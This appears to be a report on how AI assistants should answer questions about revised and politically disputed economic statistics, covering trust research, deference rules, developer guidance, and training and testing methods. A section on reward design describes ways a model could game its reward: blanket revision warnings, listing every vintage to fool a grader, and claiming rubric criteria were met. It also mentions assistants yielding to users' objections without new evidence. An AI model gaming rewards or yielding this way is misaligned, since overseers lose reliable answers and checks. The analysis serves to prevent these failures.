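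Suppose a user has seen that 895,000 fewer Americans were in work in January 2026 than in December 2025 and asks whether employment really fell that much.

> There is no good evidence that employment fell. The published figures for December and January aren't comparable, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted new population estimates in January and did not revise earlier months. The bureau estimates that, without that change, employment rose by 537,000, which is within the household survey's margin of error.

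This answer begins with the conclusion and avoids terms such as "series discontinuity", which would leave most people wondering whether they can use the number. A shorter version could leave out the margin of error but not the population estimates, because without them the user would still think many jobs had been lost.

The warning should also appear beside the figure. The Government Statistical Service advises putting critical caveats next to the points they relate to, not in footnotes or appendices. An assistant that confirmed the fall of 895,000 and mentioned the break three paragraphs later would technically have disclosed the break, but many readers would have stopped before reaching it.

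### Does stating uncertainty lower trust?

Statistical offices have long worried that admitting uncertainty would make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people in total.

In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. A third saw only an estimate, a third also saw a numerical range, and a third saw a sentence saying the estimate was uncertain. They then rated their trust from 1 to 7. The table gives the unemployment wording and the average ratings across all three topics.

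| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| An estimated 1,484,000 unemployed | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The same, with "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000" | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The same, with a sentence saying it "could be somewhat higher or lower" | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The sentence lowered trust in the number by one point, while the range lowered it by 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Combining the four online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and an explicit verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the source fell less, by 0.21 with the warning and 0.03 with the range, and the 0.03 was indistinguishable from zero.

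Stating uncertainty lowers trust in the number, by a little if the answer gives a range and by considerably more if it gives only a vague warning. Some of that loss is reasonable, because people who had assumed that a figure was exact should trust it less when they learn that it isn't. But "somewhat higher or lower" leaves readers to guess how much, and in these experiments they saw more uncertainty in that wording than in the range.

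The third experiment compared more formats among 1,200 people, using a fall in UK unemployment of 116,000. Writing "an estimated 116,000" did not make people see the number as less certain. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" made it seem less certain without a significant loss of trust. The equivalent "±99,000" lowered trust in the number by about half a point, although a similar format caused no significant loss in the next experiment, which used a nationally representative sample and a politically divisive topic, migration. People's views on immigration did not affect how they reacted to the uncertainty in that experiment.

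The last experiment ran on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of an article on the labour market saw the unemployment rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as 3.9% with the added words "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 who answered a short survey, neither the word "estimated" nor the range had a detectable effect on trust in the number or in the statisticians. These readers had chosen to take part and already rated the statisticians above 5 out of 7, so a more hostile audience might react differently.

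In research funded by the ONS, Galvão and Mitchell studied revisions rather than the margins of error that Van der Bles and colleagues studied. They surveyed more than 3,000 UK adults in November 2018, when annual GDP growth was 1.5 percent, and more than 4,000 in August 2020, when GDP had fallen by 21.7 percent. A control group saw a normal headline figure. Other groups saw the word "about", a statement that the ONS would probably revise the estimate, or a range based on past revisions, shown as numbers or as a chart.

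None of these formats significantly increased the share of people who attributed revisions to mistakes or vested interests, and all the changes were under 5 percentage points. But this measures trust indirectly, and respondents said how much they trusted ONS statistics only before they saw the figure. With about 500 people in each group, chance alone can produce differences of around 5 points, so the survey could have missed a small loss of trust.

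The ranges improved people's understanding of the figure only slightly. When asked how likely it was that true growth lay within 0.3 points of the published figure, only about 10 percent of the control group chose the right answer, which was 30 percent judging by past revisions. The most effective formats raised that share by 3 to 7 points, so more than four in five people still got it wrong. The word "about" had little effect. The ranges most helped people who knew what GDP was and had heard of and trusted the ONS. Verbal warnings made everyone else's probability estimates worse.

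The best-supported format for an assistant's answer is a value followed by a numerical range. Statistical offices generally don't publish a range for GDP, as ONS's *Communicating uncertainty in GDP estimates* (2023) acknowledges, so the assistant will usually have to calculate one from past revisions. The answer should then label it as the assistant's own calculation.

None of these experiments involved an AI assistant. The OECD describes whether AI will raise or lower trust in official statistics as an open empirical question. People may react differently to a caveat from a chatbot, because they might take it as a sign that the chatbot is unsure of its facts.

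### Too many caveats or too few

One objection to all this is that caveats bury the answer. The UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) warns producers against presenting too much information as well as too little. In van der Bles and colleagues' second experiment, making the range half or twice as wide did not change how uncertain people thought the number was, and neither did replacing "somewhat" with "slightly" or "a lot". If readers can't tell a large uncertainty from a small one, an assistant that attaches a warning to every figure will make reliable and unreliable ones look alike. This is the best argument for mentioning revision only when it could change the answer.

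A caveat can also be short. The range in the BBC article took four words, and the second sentence of the shortest jobs answer takes five. Unlike the reader of a press release, someone talking to an assistant can ask for more detail, but only about revisions they know exist, so the assistant has to mention the ones that matter.

The opposite objection is that any bare number misleads. Galvão and Mitchell's results support a weaker version of this. People who saw only the headline figure gave it, on average, about an even chance of being exactly right, but they were poor at judging how wrong it might be. When asked for the highest and lowest growth rates that wouldn't surprise them, the typical respondent in the control group gave a range 1 percentage point wide in 2018 and 10 points wide in 2020. If past revisions are a guide, a range covering 90 percent of outcomes would have been about 2.6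 points wide in both years. A bare "3.4 percent" therefore leaves people to guess the size of the error, though a bare "yes" does no harm when the question is "Did the economy grow?"

The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation enforces the code. *Uncertainty in official statistics* (2024), an article from inside the regulator, criticises producers who present estimates as fixed quantities and those who merely tell readers to treat them "with caution". The regulator's *Short Guide to Standard 7* (2025) asks producers to consider the likely size and direction of the uncertainty, what it implies for the use of the figures, and the risk of misleading people. The code also tells public bodies not to place "undue certainty" on figures when they use statistics in speeches and social media posts. The code doesn't bind AI companies, but anyone may adopt it.

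After reviewing the UK's GDP revisions in 2023, the regulator recommended that the ONS make uncertainty a key message in itself. A contribution to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Revising GDP* replied that communicating uncertainty has proved difficult in practice, and pointed to the problems that the Bernanke Review found with the Bank of England's fan charts, which show a range of possible values as shaded bands. An assistant has an easier task than either institution because it knows what the user asked and can choose the caveat that bears on it, rather than having to write one release for everybody.

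However, an assistant may have to look for that caveat. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Approaches to presenting uncertainty in the statistical system* found that producers describe uncertainty better in bulletins and methods documents than in data tables, dashboards and downloads. An assistant that gets a figure from a database may therefore need to check the bulletin as well.

The regulator prefers telling people what they can and can't conclude from a figure to telling them to treat it "with caution". The Government Statistical Service gives an example from the Department for Transport, which reported that road deaths had fallen from 1,799 to 1,710 in a year and added that natural variation probably explained the difference. An assistant can describe a small monthly change in US payrolls the same way.

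## How far should an assistant defer to the statistical office in a dispute?

When a president calls a GDP figure fake, an assistant has to decide how much weight to give the statistical office's account. It could always side with the office, judge the evidence itself, or report both sides without a verdict. Two questions show where each policy goes wrong. One is about the US growth estimate that President Trump called fake. The other is about Argentina, where the official inflation rate for the year to December 2012 was 10.8 percent, while opposition members of Congress published an average of private estimates that put it at 25.6 percent.

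| Policy | Was the pre-election US GDP figure fake? | What was Argentina's inflation in 2012? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong deference | No | 10.8 percent |
| Independent weighing | Hard to predict, because the circumstances look suspicious | Around 25 percent |
| Neutral reporting | Trump says it was, economists say it wasn't | 10.8 percent according to the government, 25.6 according to its critics |

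### Strong deference

The statistical office has the survey returns, the method and the legal mandate, and an assistant has none of these. An assistant also gives similar answers to many people, so its mistaken suspicions would spread further than one economist's.

The main worry is that an assistant will suspect genuine figures. Suppose one official figure in 1,000 is false, and an assistant recognises 90 percent of the false ones but also wrongly suspects 1 percent of the genuine ones. Out of 100,000 figures, it would flag 90 false ones and 999 genuine ones, so more than nine in ten of its suspicions would be wrong. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar wherever most official figures are genuine.

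The argument depends on false figures being rare, but they weren't rare in Argentina after 2007. If half of an office's figures are false, the same assistant's suspicions are right 99 percent of the time. How much an assistant should defer to an office therefore depends on the country and the period.

An assistant that deferred to Argentina's statistical office would also have done harm. It would have told a worker whose wages rose 20 percent in 2012 that the purchasing power of those wages had risen 8 percent, whereas private estimates implied a fall of more than 4 percent.

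Even when an assistant should defer to the statistical office, it should rely on the office's own release rather than on politicians' descriptions of it. After the November revision to US growth, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes the Bureau of Economic Analysis, credited exports. Hanson compared this with the bureau's report, which showed that exports fell during the quarter and that the upward revision came from investment and consumer spending.

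### Independent weighing

In the dispute over Argentina's inflation figures, an assistant that weighed the evidence would have done better than one that deferred to the statistical office. But an assistant collects no prices itself, so in practice it has to choose which outside sources to believe. It should name those sources so that users can check them, which they couldn't do with its general impression.

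In the American case, none of the suspicious circumstances shows that anyone altered the 3.4 percent figure. These include the timing just before an election, the size of the revision, the August 2025 dismissal and the Commerce Department's weaker rules. An assistant weighing the evidence could go wrong by combining them into a story of manipulation.

The accusation itself adds almost no evidence that the figure is fake. An accusation is evidence only if the accuser would be less likely to make it about an honest figure. According to Hanson, Trump cheered a first estimate of 4.3 percent in December 2025, and the post that called the 3.4 percent figure fake also described the pre-election data as "the good numbers already released". Someone who judges first estimates by whether they are welcome could have made the same accusation against an honest figure.

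### Neutral reporting

Neutral reporting appeals to a company whose users disagree about politics. An assistant that says whether a president's accusation is true may lose the trust of people who voted for him, including on questions that don't involve him.

If an assistant gives every denial equal space, anyone can make a sound figure look doubtful by denying it. An assistant that reports Trump's claim of a late correction should also report the bureau's release calendar, which settles the matter. A reader given two inflation rates for Argentina and no guidance may average them and settle on 18 percent, a rate that nobody had estimated.

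An assistant is right to withhold a verdict when specialists disagree and the evidence is inconclusive, as with India's growth after 2011. But it should assess the evidence in each dispute before doing so, rather than withhold a verdict every time.

### A graded rule

The assistant should report the official figure, label it as official, and state who disputes it and on what evidence. It should then give a verdict no stronger than that evidence supports.

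| Evidence about the figure | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An accusation, with other evidence supporting the figure | Almost certainly not falsified | US growth, third quarter of 2026 |
| Weaker safeguards, but no contrary data | No sign of falsification, though interference may now be easier | Other Commerce Department figures since August 2026 |
| Specialists disagree about a published method | Unresolved, with the main estimates and why they differ | India's growth, 2011-12 to 2016-17 |
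| Independent data contradict the figure | Probably wrong | Argentina's inflation, as seen in January 2013 |
| Independent data contradict it, an international body has censured it, and the office itself now warns against it | Not credible | Argentina's inflation, as seen today |

Without contrary evidence, the rule gives the same answer as strong deference, which keeps false alarms rare. Accusations often contain several claims, and the assistant should judge each one separately. Trump's claims that the revision was late and that it set a record are false, while his claim that the error was deliberate is only unsupported.

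The rule is slow to reach a verdict. In the spring of 2007, an assistant following it would have warned about Argentina's safeguards without judging the official figure. An assistant that took an official's dismissal as proof of falsification would have been right about Argentina sooner, but wrong about US job figures after August 2025.

Choosing between the rows is also a matter of judgement. Two careful people could follow the rule and still disagree about whether a particular set of independent data is good enough to justify "probably wrong". But the rule requires the assistant to state the evidence, so the user can disagree too.

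### Two answers

As of early December 2026, the rule gives this answer to "Was the pre-election GDP figure fake?"

> The first estimate of third-quarter growth was almost certainly not deliberately wrong. The Bureau of Economic Analysis put growth at 3.4 percent, then raised it to 4.3 percent on 25 November, a date it had announced in February. President Trump has offered no evidence for his claim that the first figure was wrong on purpose. The revision was larger than usual, though the bureau has made much larger ones, and it came mainly from revised data on software prices and retail sales. The next estimate is due on 23 December.

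"Almost certainly" is there because no outsider can completely rule out a bad motive. "There is no evidence" would be too weak, because the calendar and the new data are evidence that the revision was routine.

The answer leaves out the Commerce Department's weaker rules because nothing connects them to this estimate, and mentioning them would suggest a connection. They matter to someone who asks whether to trust the bureau in future.

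The question "What was Argentina's inflation in 2012?" needs a different kind of answer.

> Argentina's official inflation rate was 10.8 percent, but the real rate was probably around 25 percent, though nobody knows it exactly. Opposition members of Congress published an average of private economists' estimates, which came to 25.6 percent. The official index had been understating inflation for years, and the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data in February 2013. The country's statistical office now advises caution with everything it published from 2007 to 2015.

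The answer gives the official figure first because the user may have seen it elsewhere and needs to know what it is. The last sentence keeps the answer from presenting an alternative figure with false certainty. Alberto Cavallo's better-tested comparison with online prices ended in March 2011, so it supports the direction of the error in 2012 but not its exact size.

In January 2013, before the censure, the assistant should have given both numbers and said that the official one was probably much too low.

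### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, including honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that objectivity remains the default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it guesses that the user would like it.

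An earlier version of the Model Spec, from October 2025, gave detailed guidance that applies directly to disputed figures. OpenAI (2025) told models to describe significant views fairly and to "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Where no valid opposing view existed, they were to answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality". They could explain that a theory had no factual support, but were not to try to persuade the user. Deliberately leaving out information that would materially change the user's understanding counted as lying by omission. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says the October 2026 update changed little in philosophy or practice.

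All this fits the graded rule fairly well, but the 2025 wording implies that acceptance matches the evidence, which was not true in Argentina, at least inside the government. The wording also favours "reliable sources" but doesn't settle how to handle a dispute over whether the usual source is still reliable.

A second gap is that the 2025 version let developers replace the objective default in their own products, and OpenAI acknowledged that users might not know. A ministry that built an assistant on OpenAI's models could have told it to present every official figure as correct. OpenAI made an exception for places where people expect objectivity, especially ChatGPT itself, but a government information service is arguably such a place too.

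Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering the question. It says that the company's model, Claude, should match its confidence to the evidence and sound reasoning, even where that conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. Claude should be reticent on contested political questions but speak plainly when the evidence on a factual matter is clear. One reason it gives, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that people need to be able to trust what increasingly influential AIs tell them about the world.

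An assistant therefore shouldn't defer strongly to the statistical office, though if it is calibrated it should still have high confidence in most official figures. This doesn't settle how much evidence should outweigh an office's good record, but the false-alarm calculation above suggests that it should take a lot.

### Rules for AI that the US government buys

The US government's own rules on truthfulness apply to the language models it buys. The White House budget office, OMB, set out two principles in December 2025, and the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) says federal agencies must enforce them in their purchasing.

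The "truth-seeking" principle in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires models to be truthful when users want facts or analysis, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The "ideological neutrality" principle forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

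Taken literally, the first principle supports the graded rule. An honest assistant would acknowledge contradictory information about Argentina, but wouldn't invent a contradiction about US third-quarter growth just because a politician has made an accusation. But the principle doesn't specify who decides which information is reliable. If a federal employee asks an assistant whether the GDP figure was fake, the accurate answer contradicts the president, whose government bought the assistant. An official could call that answer truthful or partisan, and the two principles alone wouldn't settle which it is.

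The budget office also wants vendors to measure and disclose their models' political bias, according to Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. One common approach is to send a model matching requests from the left and the right and check that it treats them alike. This works for essay requests, but for accusations about statistics it would penalise a model that accepted a well-supported charge against one party and rejected an unsupported one against the other. To be fair, the test has to pair accusations that are backed by equally strong evidence as well as matched politically.

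### When the government also regulates the developer

A government that can fine, license or ban an AI developer can influence answers without asking for a change, because the developer may train its models to avoid contradicting official figures. By 2012, Argentina's government had fined consultancies for publishing inflation estimates above the official figures, and an assistant answering questions there would have been an obvious next target.

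The best protection is for the developer to adopt one rule for all countries and publish it before a dispute begins, so that outsiders can notice if the developer later softens it for one government. Outsiders can also test the assistant by changing only the country's name in the evidence they give it. If it calls a figure "probably wrong" when the evidence is about Argentina, it should reach the same verdict when the evidence is about the country that regulates its developer. This test would also expose an assistant that is harsher on a government with which its developer is quarrelling.

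If the law forbids an honest answer, the assistant should refuse openly. OpenAI's 2025 document has a useful ranking, written for conflicts over confidential instructions. A good answer is best, followed by a refusal, a misleading omission and then a false statement. For Argentina, giving only "10.8 percent" would be a misleading omission. Saying "The official figure is 10.8 percent, and I can't discuss other estimates here" at least lets the user know that other estimates exist.

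An assistant may be able to give a fuller answer by attributing disputed estimates to whoever published them. The consultancies risked fines for publishing their own estimates, but opposition members of Congress could publish an average of them, and an assistant could have cited that average by name. Whether this would have protected the assistant's developer depends on each country's law.

### When the user wants a particular answer

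Some users will reject the verdict and insist on another. Language models tend to agree with users, so an assistant may abandon a correct answer after two or three objections that contain no new evidence.

OpenAI's 2025 document included an example in which a user demands that the assistant pick a side in an unnamed debate, and the assistant picks one with an imaginary coin flip. That is a friendly response to a debate about tastes or values, but it would be a bad answer about the GDP figure, where the evidence already favours one side. The assistant should keep its verdict and tell the user what would change it.

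> I still think it was a routine revision. I would change my mind if, for example, records showed that the bureau had the later data in October and deliberately left them out. If you want, I can write the best case for suspicion without inventing evidence.

The offer matters because people are entitled to ask for one side of an argument. An assistant making an honest case for suspicion could cite the size of the revision, the 2025 dismissal and the weaker rules at the Commerce Department. It could add that software prices, which contributed to the revision, are among those the bureau began to measure differently in June, but it couldn't claim that the release was late.

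The assistant should treat users on the other side the same way. Someone who dislikes Trump may want to hear that the bureau made the June changes to flatter his record on inflation. A similar suspicion was behind Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter in August. The assistant can confirm the changes and their expected effect on measured inflation, but should add that neither establishes the motive.

Nobody seems to have published a test of how assistants answer questions about disputed statistics, or of how long they hold to a correct answer under political pressure. The nearest results come from other subjects. Chatbots had trouble with slightly false premises in questions about BBC news, which is a worrying sign for a question such as "Why did they fake the GDP figure?" The benchmark on conflicting documents had only five questions involving misinformation, too few to draw conclusions from.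 Developers' documents describe intended behaviour, so they can't substitute for such tests. OpenAI acknowledged in October, as 林 reports, that its models did not yet fully follow the new Model Spec.

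## How can assistants be trained to handle revisions?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains an assistant on revision histories. The closest work is in law, where new versions of a text also replace old ones on known dates. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, trained an assistant to find Chinese statutes as they stood in a given year. The methods below are proposals for official statistics, supported by results from law, finance and small experiments with invented facts.

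Developers can teach a model to handle revisions at three stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from example answers. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's own answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

### Dated text and models with a cutoff

Models may blend vintages partly because their training documents lack dates, so the simplest remedy is to put the publication date at the top of each document during pretraining. *Reading or Remembering?* cites 2022 work by Dhingra and colleagues in which timestamps improved recall of facts that change over time.

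The date attached to training text has to be the publication date, which web data often lack. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sorted pages by the date a crawler collected them, although a page collected in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s. This was enough for the paper's aim of keeping later information out of a model. But using the crawl date could label an old article that puts 2025 job growth at 584,000 as text from December 2026.

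A stricter method is to train a model only on text from before a cutoff, so that it can't use later figures because they were not in its training data. The tests with pretended dates showed that telling a model to ignore later data doesn't work reliably. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes yearly versions of ChronoGPT, with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024, that were trained to follow instructions. This training used only example conversations that GPT-4.1 judged, with maximum confidence, to contain nothing from after 1999. When asked to complete a list of US presidents, no version correctly named a president elected after its cutoff.

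These models are much weaker than ordinary ones. An automatic judge preferred the 1999 version's answers to those of a similarly sized chat model only 12.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean equal quality. The 2024 version, whose cutoff excluded very little text, reached only 16.8 percent. Most of the gap therefore probably arises because the chat model was trained on about 31 times as much text.

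In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) narrowed the gap between date-limited and unrestricted models by training a 4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (word fragments) of date-filtered text. It averaged 58.1 percent on seven reasoning and language benchmarks, against 48.9 for ChronoGPT and 69.2 for Gemma-3-4B, a Google model of the same size with no date limit. Kelly and colleagues conclude that a cutoff reduces performance very little. That seems to understate the loss, because Google's Gemma-3-1B, a quarter of the size, averaged 58.5. The gap with the best current models is far larger. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on period text scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2.

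*TiMoE* (2025) describes a compromise, a single model with separate parts trained on data from different periods. The model switches off any part trained on data from after the date in the question. On time-sensitive questions, it did about 3 percent better than ordinary models of similar size.

Cutoffs help a researcher test a forecast without hindsight, but they work poorly for revisions. A late cutoff includes every vintage, and an early one excludes the newer figures that an assistant needs to explain what changed.

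### Remembering vintages or looking them up

In *Engram Injection*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) directly compared memory with lookup, using invented personal facts that change, such as a user preferring Boston and later Seattle. They stored the facts in small sets of weights added to a 3-billion-parameter model, and supplied the current time as a set of numbers. They then asked the same question for a time before the change and a time after it, and counted the pair as correct only if both answers were right.

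The model answered none of 62 pairs correctly from memory. When the prompt contained every dated record up to the time in question, it got 59 right, and with only the four most relevant of those records, it got all 62. In a separate experiment the model recalled 92 of 100 facts, so the main problem was that it had not learned when each value applied, rather than a failure to store the values.

The researchers tested only one small model, and only on facts exactly seven days old, an age they had left out of training. A larger model trained on more examples might do better.

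In an earlier run of the same study, lookup also failed without a date filter. The table gives the number of pairs answered correctly out of 75. An answer counted as correct if it contained the expected value.

| Records in the prompt | All dates | Only records up to the date asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 19 | 67 |
| Four retrieved records | 7 | 66 |

Without the filter, the model usually got the later question right and the earlier one wrong. An assistant choosing between several vintages of a GDP figure could make the same mistake, so the database should do the filtering.

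The legal assistant had such a database, which stored each version of an article with the dates it was in force and returned only versions valid at the time in question. Fan and colleagues scored how closely the assistant reproduced the right version of an article. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 96.7 out of 100, while the best competitor, DeepSeek-V3.2 answering from memory, scored 63.3. The main results include no untrained model with the same database, so they don't show how much of the gain came from training.

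Over 112 training steps, the number of the assistant's searches that mentioned a date rose from about 100 to over 250, although the reward covered only the format and the final answer. This is the most encouraging result for statistics, because searching without specifying a vintage is one of the main ways an assistant gets an old figure wrong. But finding the right version wasn't always enough. The trained assistant predicted prison terms no better than two other search agents did.

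*FinTradeBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial reasoning, also favours retrieval over fine-tuning for exact figures from a particular date.

Assistants should therefore look up the numbers rather than rely on memorised values, which would also become outdated at the next release. Looking them up adds little text to the prompt. In the experiment with invented facts, prompts with retrieved records averaged only 144 tokens. Memory is better suited to knowledge that changes slowly, such as which series counts jobs, when the yearly benchmark arrives and why a new base year prevents a comparison. An assistant needs that knowledge to write a good query.

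### Four questions from one figure

Fine-tuning can teach an assistant which vintage to request and how to use the result. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that employers added 50,000 jobs in December 2025. It revised this to 48,000 on 11 February 2026 and to a loss of 17,000 on 6 March. These revisions yield at least four training examples.

| Question, asked in December 2026 | Vintage to request | Target answer |
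|---|---|---|
| How many jobs did US employers add in December 2025? | Latest and first | The latest estimate is a loss of 17,000. The bureau first reported a gain of 50,000. |
| What was the official estimate at the end of February 2026? | 28 February 2026 | A gain of 48,000 |
| A newspaper wrote on 12 January 2026 that employers had added 50,000 jobs in December. Was it right? | 12 January 2026 and latest | Yes by the figures of the day, but the latest estimate is a loss of 17,000. |
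| Did employers add more than 200,000 jobs in December 2025? | Latest | No |

The last example teaches restraint. The answer is "no" in every vintage, so mentioning the revision would only distract.

Each example also needs the date of the user's question. On 20 January 2026, the right answer to the first question was a gain of 50,000, and an example with that date must not contain anything published later. A program can generate many examples from an archive. Agyekum and Obese found that the bureau revises each month's payroll figure 12.9 times on average, so 25 years of data would contain over 4,000 values.

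The program should fill in the numbers, and a language model should only reword the questions. Yan and colleagues used a similar safeguard when they had a model turn web pages into about 60,000 question-and-answer pairs for each year. They allowed only words from the source page and a list of connecting words, and a script rejected any pair that broke the rule. With this rule, an example written from the January jobs release couldn't include a figure that first appeared in March.

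Developers may not need to write every kind of question for every figure. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) found that a model can learn a fact through one kind of request and still fail to retrieve it through another. But a small amount of training on the second kind helped the model retrieve facts it had never seen in that form. A few thousand varied examples might therefore teach a model to handle different kinds of questions about many series, although the experiments used controlled facts and larger models may behave differently.

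Training examples also need careful labels, because the earliest value in an archive isn't always a first estimate. In *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, Ahmed (2026) labels that value "first archived" until someone has checked whether it is a first estimate. The examples can't come from ALFRED, because the St. Louis Fed bans its use for AI training.

### A simple reward

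For reinforcement learning, a program has to turn each answer into a score. One simple formula is

R = V + ½·N·W − ½·(1 − N)·W.

V is 1 if the answer gives the right value for the requested vintage and 0 otherwise. N is 1 if a revision matters to the question, under the rule for mentioning revisions, and 0 otherwise. W is 1 if the answer mentions a revision and 0 otherwise. The formula gives one point for the right value, adds half a point for mentioning a revision that matters and subtracts half a point for mentioning one that doesn't.

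| Question | Answer | V | N | W | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many jobs did employers add in December 2025? | The latest estimate is a loss of 17,000, after a first estimate of +50,000. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| The same | They added 50,000. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did they add more than 200,000? | No, they lost 17,000, but this figure may be revised. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

V has to check the number, its sign and its unit exactly. The legal reward gave full credit for reciting an article if the text was at least 95 percent similar to the original. That threshold is sensible for a long statute, but a long sentence about jobs could meet it with "gained" in place of "lost".

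N has to reflect what was known on the date of the question. If developers set N by looking at what happened next, they would reward the model for guessing which estimates would change a lot.

### How a model could exploit the reward

A model's easiest shortcut is to attach "this figure may be revised" to every answer. Suppose the warning earns half a point when a revision matters and loses half a point when it doesn't. If revisions matter in a share p of the training questions, always adding the warning earns an average of ½p − ½(1 − p), or p − ½, per question. Developers who build their questions from heavily revised figures might have p = 0.8. Always warning would then earn 0.3 points per question, while perfect judgement would earn 0.4, so the model could get three-quarters of the available credit without learning to judge when a warning is needed.

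A larger penalty would stop a model from always warning about revisions, but it would also discourage useful warnings. With a penalty of 2 points, a model gains from mentioning a revision only if it is more than 80 percent sure that the revision matters, so it would stay silent in many cases where a mention would probably help. It is better to keep the smaller penalty and balance the questions so that the revision matters in half of them. Always warning then earns nothing on average, while perfect judgement earns 0.25 points per question.

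Even when a revision matters, the formula gives a vague warning such as "may be revised" the same credit as the actual old value. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a model trained against a list of criteria increasingly claimed that its answers met them, even when the requested explanation was missing. The researchers regraded those answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each point, and removed the credit if there was none. For revisions, a program can give credit only if the answer states the earlier value and that value matches the archive. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also lists overly cautious answers among its examples of exploited rewards, so the problem isn't limited to statistics.

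If the grading program only searches for the expected value, a model could earn the reward by listing every vintage. In the experiment with invented facts, the memory-based models got 11 of 62 pairs right according to a search for the expected value, but none according to a review of the complete answers. In some of those answers, the models gave the right value alongside conflicting ones or said they didn't know it. The program should therefore reward an answer only if it clearly presents the right value as the one for the requested vintage.

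The formula also gives a wrong number and an honest "I couldn't find it" the same score of zero, so an assistant loses nothing by guessing. Subtracting a point for a wrong value would fix that. A harder case is the answer "payrolls barely changed in December". Given the sampling error, it is a fair description of a loss of 17,000, but it earns no credit because it contains no number.

Developers should look for such tricks before training starts. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a list of criteria in advance, and also describes Rubric Dropout, which randomly omits some criteria at each training step. Dropout would probably help less here because the formula has only three parts. It would be more useful to write a few dozen bad answers designed to exploit the formula, then adjust it until good answers score higher.

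### Forecasting models that use vintages

Economists have already trained forecasting models on old vintages. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) first trained a small model on about ten million invented series. For each monthly vintage of US data, they fitted standard economic models to the figures available at the time, simulated data from those models and fine-tuned the small model on the simulated data. Each vintage includes revised figures for earlier months, so the model doesn't learn from first estimates alone.

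In tests on 123 US series from 1999 to 2024, the model's typical error one month ahead was 2.9 percent smaller than a simple model's, which predicts each series from its own last value. For payrolls, the reduction was 25 percent. Chronos-2, a much larger general forecaster without this training, reduced the error by 2.3 percent across all series. The two models differ in too many ways for that comparison to show that training on vintages improves forecasts. The main benefit of such training is a fair test, because the model can't have seen later revisions.

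Assistants can also be trained on examples built only from the data available on each example's date, but fine-tuning them for every new vintage, as is done with MACROCAST, is impractical. MACROCAST has only a million parameters, so fine-tuning it takes nine minutes, while language models have billions. It also works from one vintage at a time and produces only forecasts, so it couldn't explain why December's job figure changed.

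Ahmed's proposal, published in September 2026, would give a forecasting model the revision history as well as the latest figures. The model's inputs include how far each figure has moved, how many times it has changed and how long ago it first appeared. The model would forecast both the next first estimate and its value 180 days later.

An assistant has to forecast the initial and revised figures together to say anything useful about the revision. Suppose each forecast has a standard deviation of 1 point. If their errors are independent, the revision has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the revision's standard deviation is only √(1 + 1 − 1.8), or about 0.45 points.

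So far, Ahmed has run the system only on synthetic data and without Chronos-2, the model it is meant to build on. If it works on real figures, an assistant could call it as a tool when someone asks how much a first estimate might be revised. Until then, it is safer to base the answer on the average size of past revisions.

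## How can assistants be tested against real revision histories?

A fair test needs questions with a known right answer for every date, and archives of old figures can supply those answers. If y(t, v) is the value for period t in vintage v, the right answer for a date τ is y(t, v*), where v* is the latest vintage published on or before τ. Agyekum and Obese use this rule to reconstruct what forecasters knew. Under this rule, the right answer to "What was the official estimate of 2025 US job growth on 20 February 2026?" is 181,000, and a program can apply the rule to thousands of other figures. No published benchmark seems to test assistants this way, so the question types and scores below are proposals.

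### Archives of old figures

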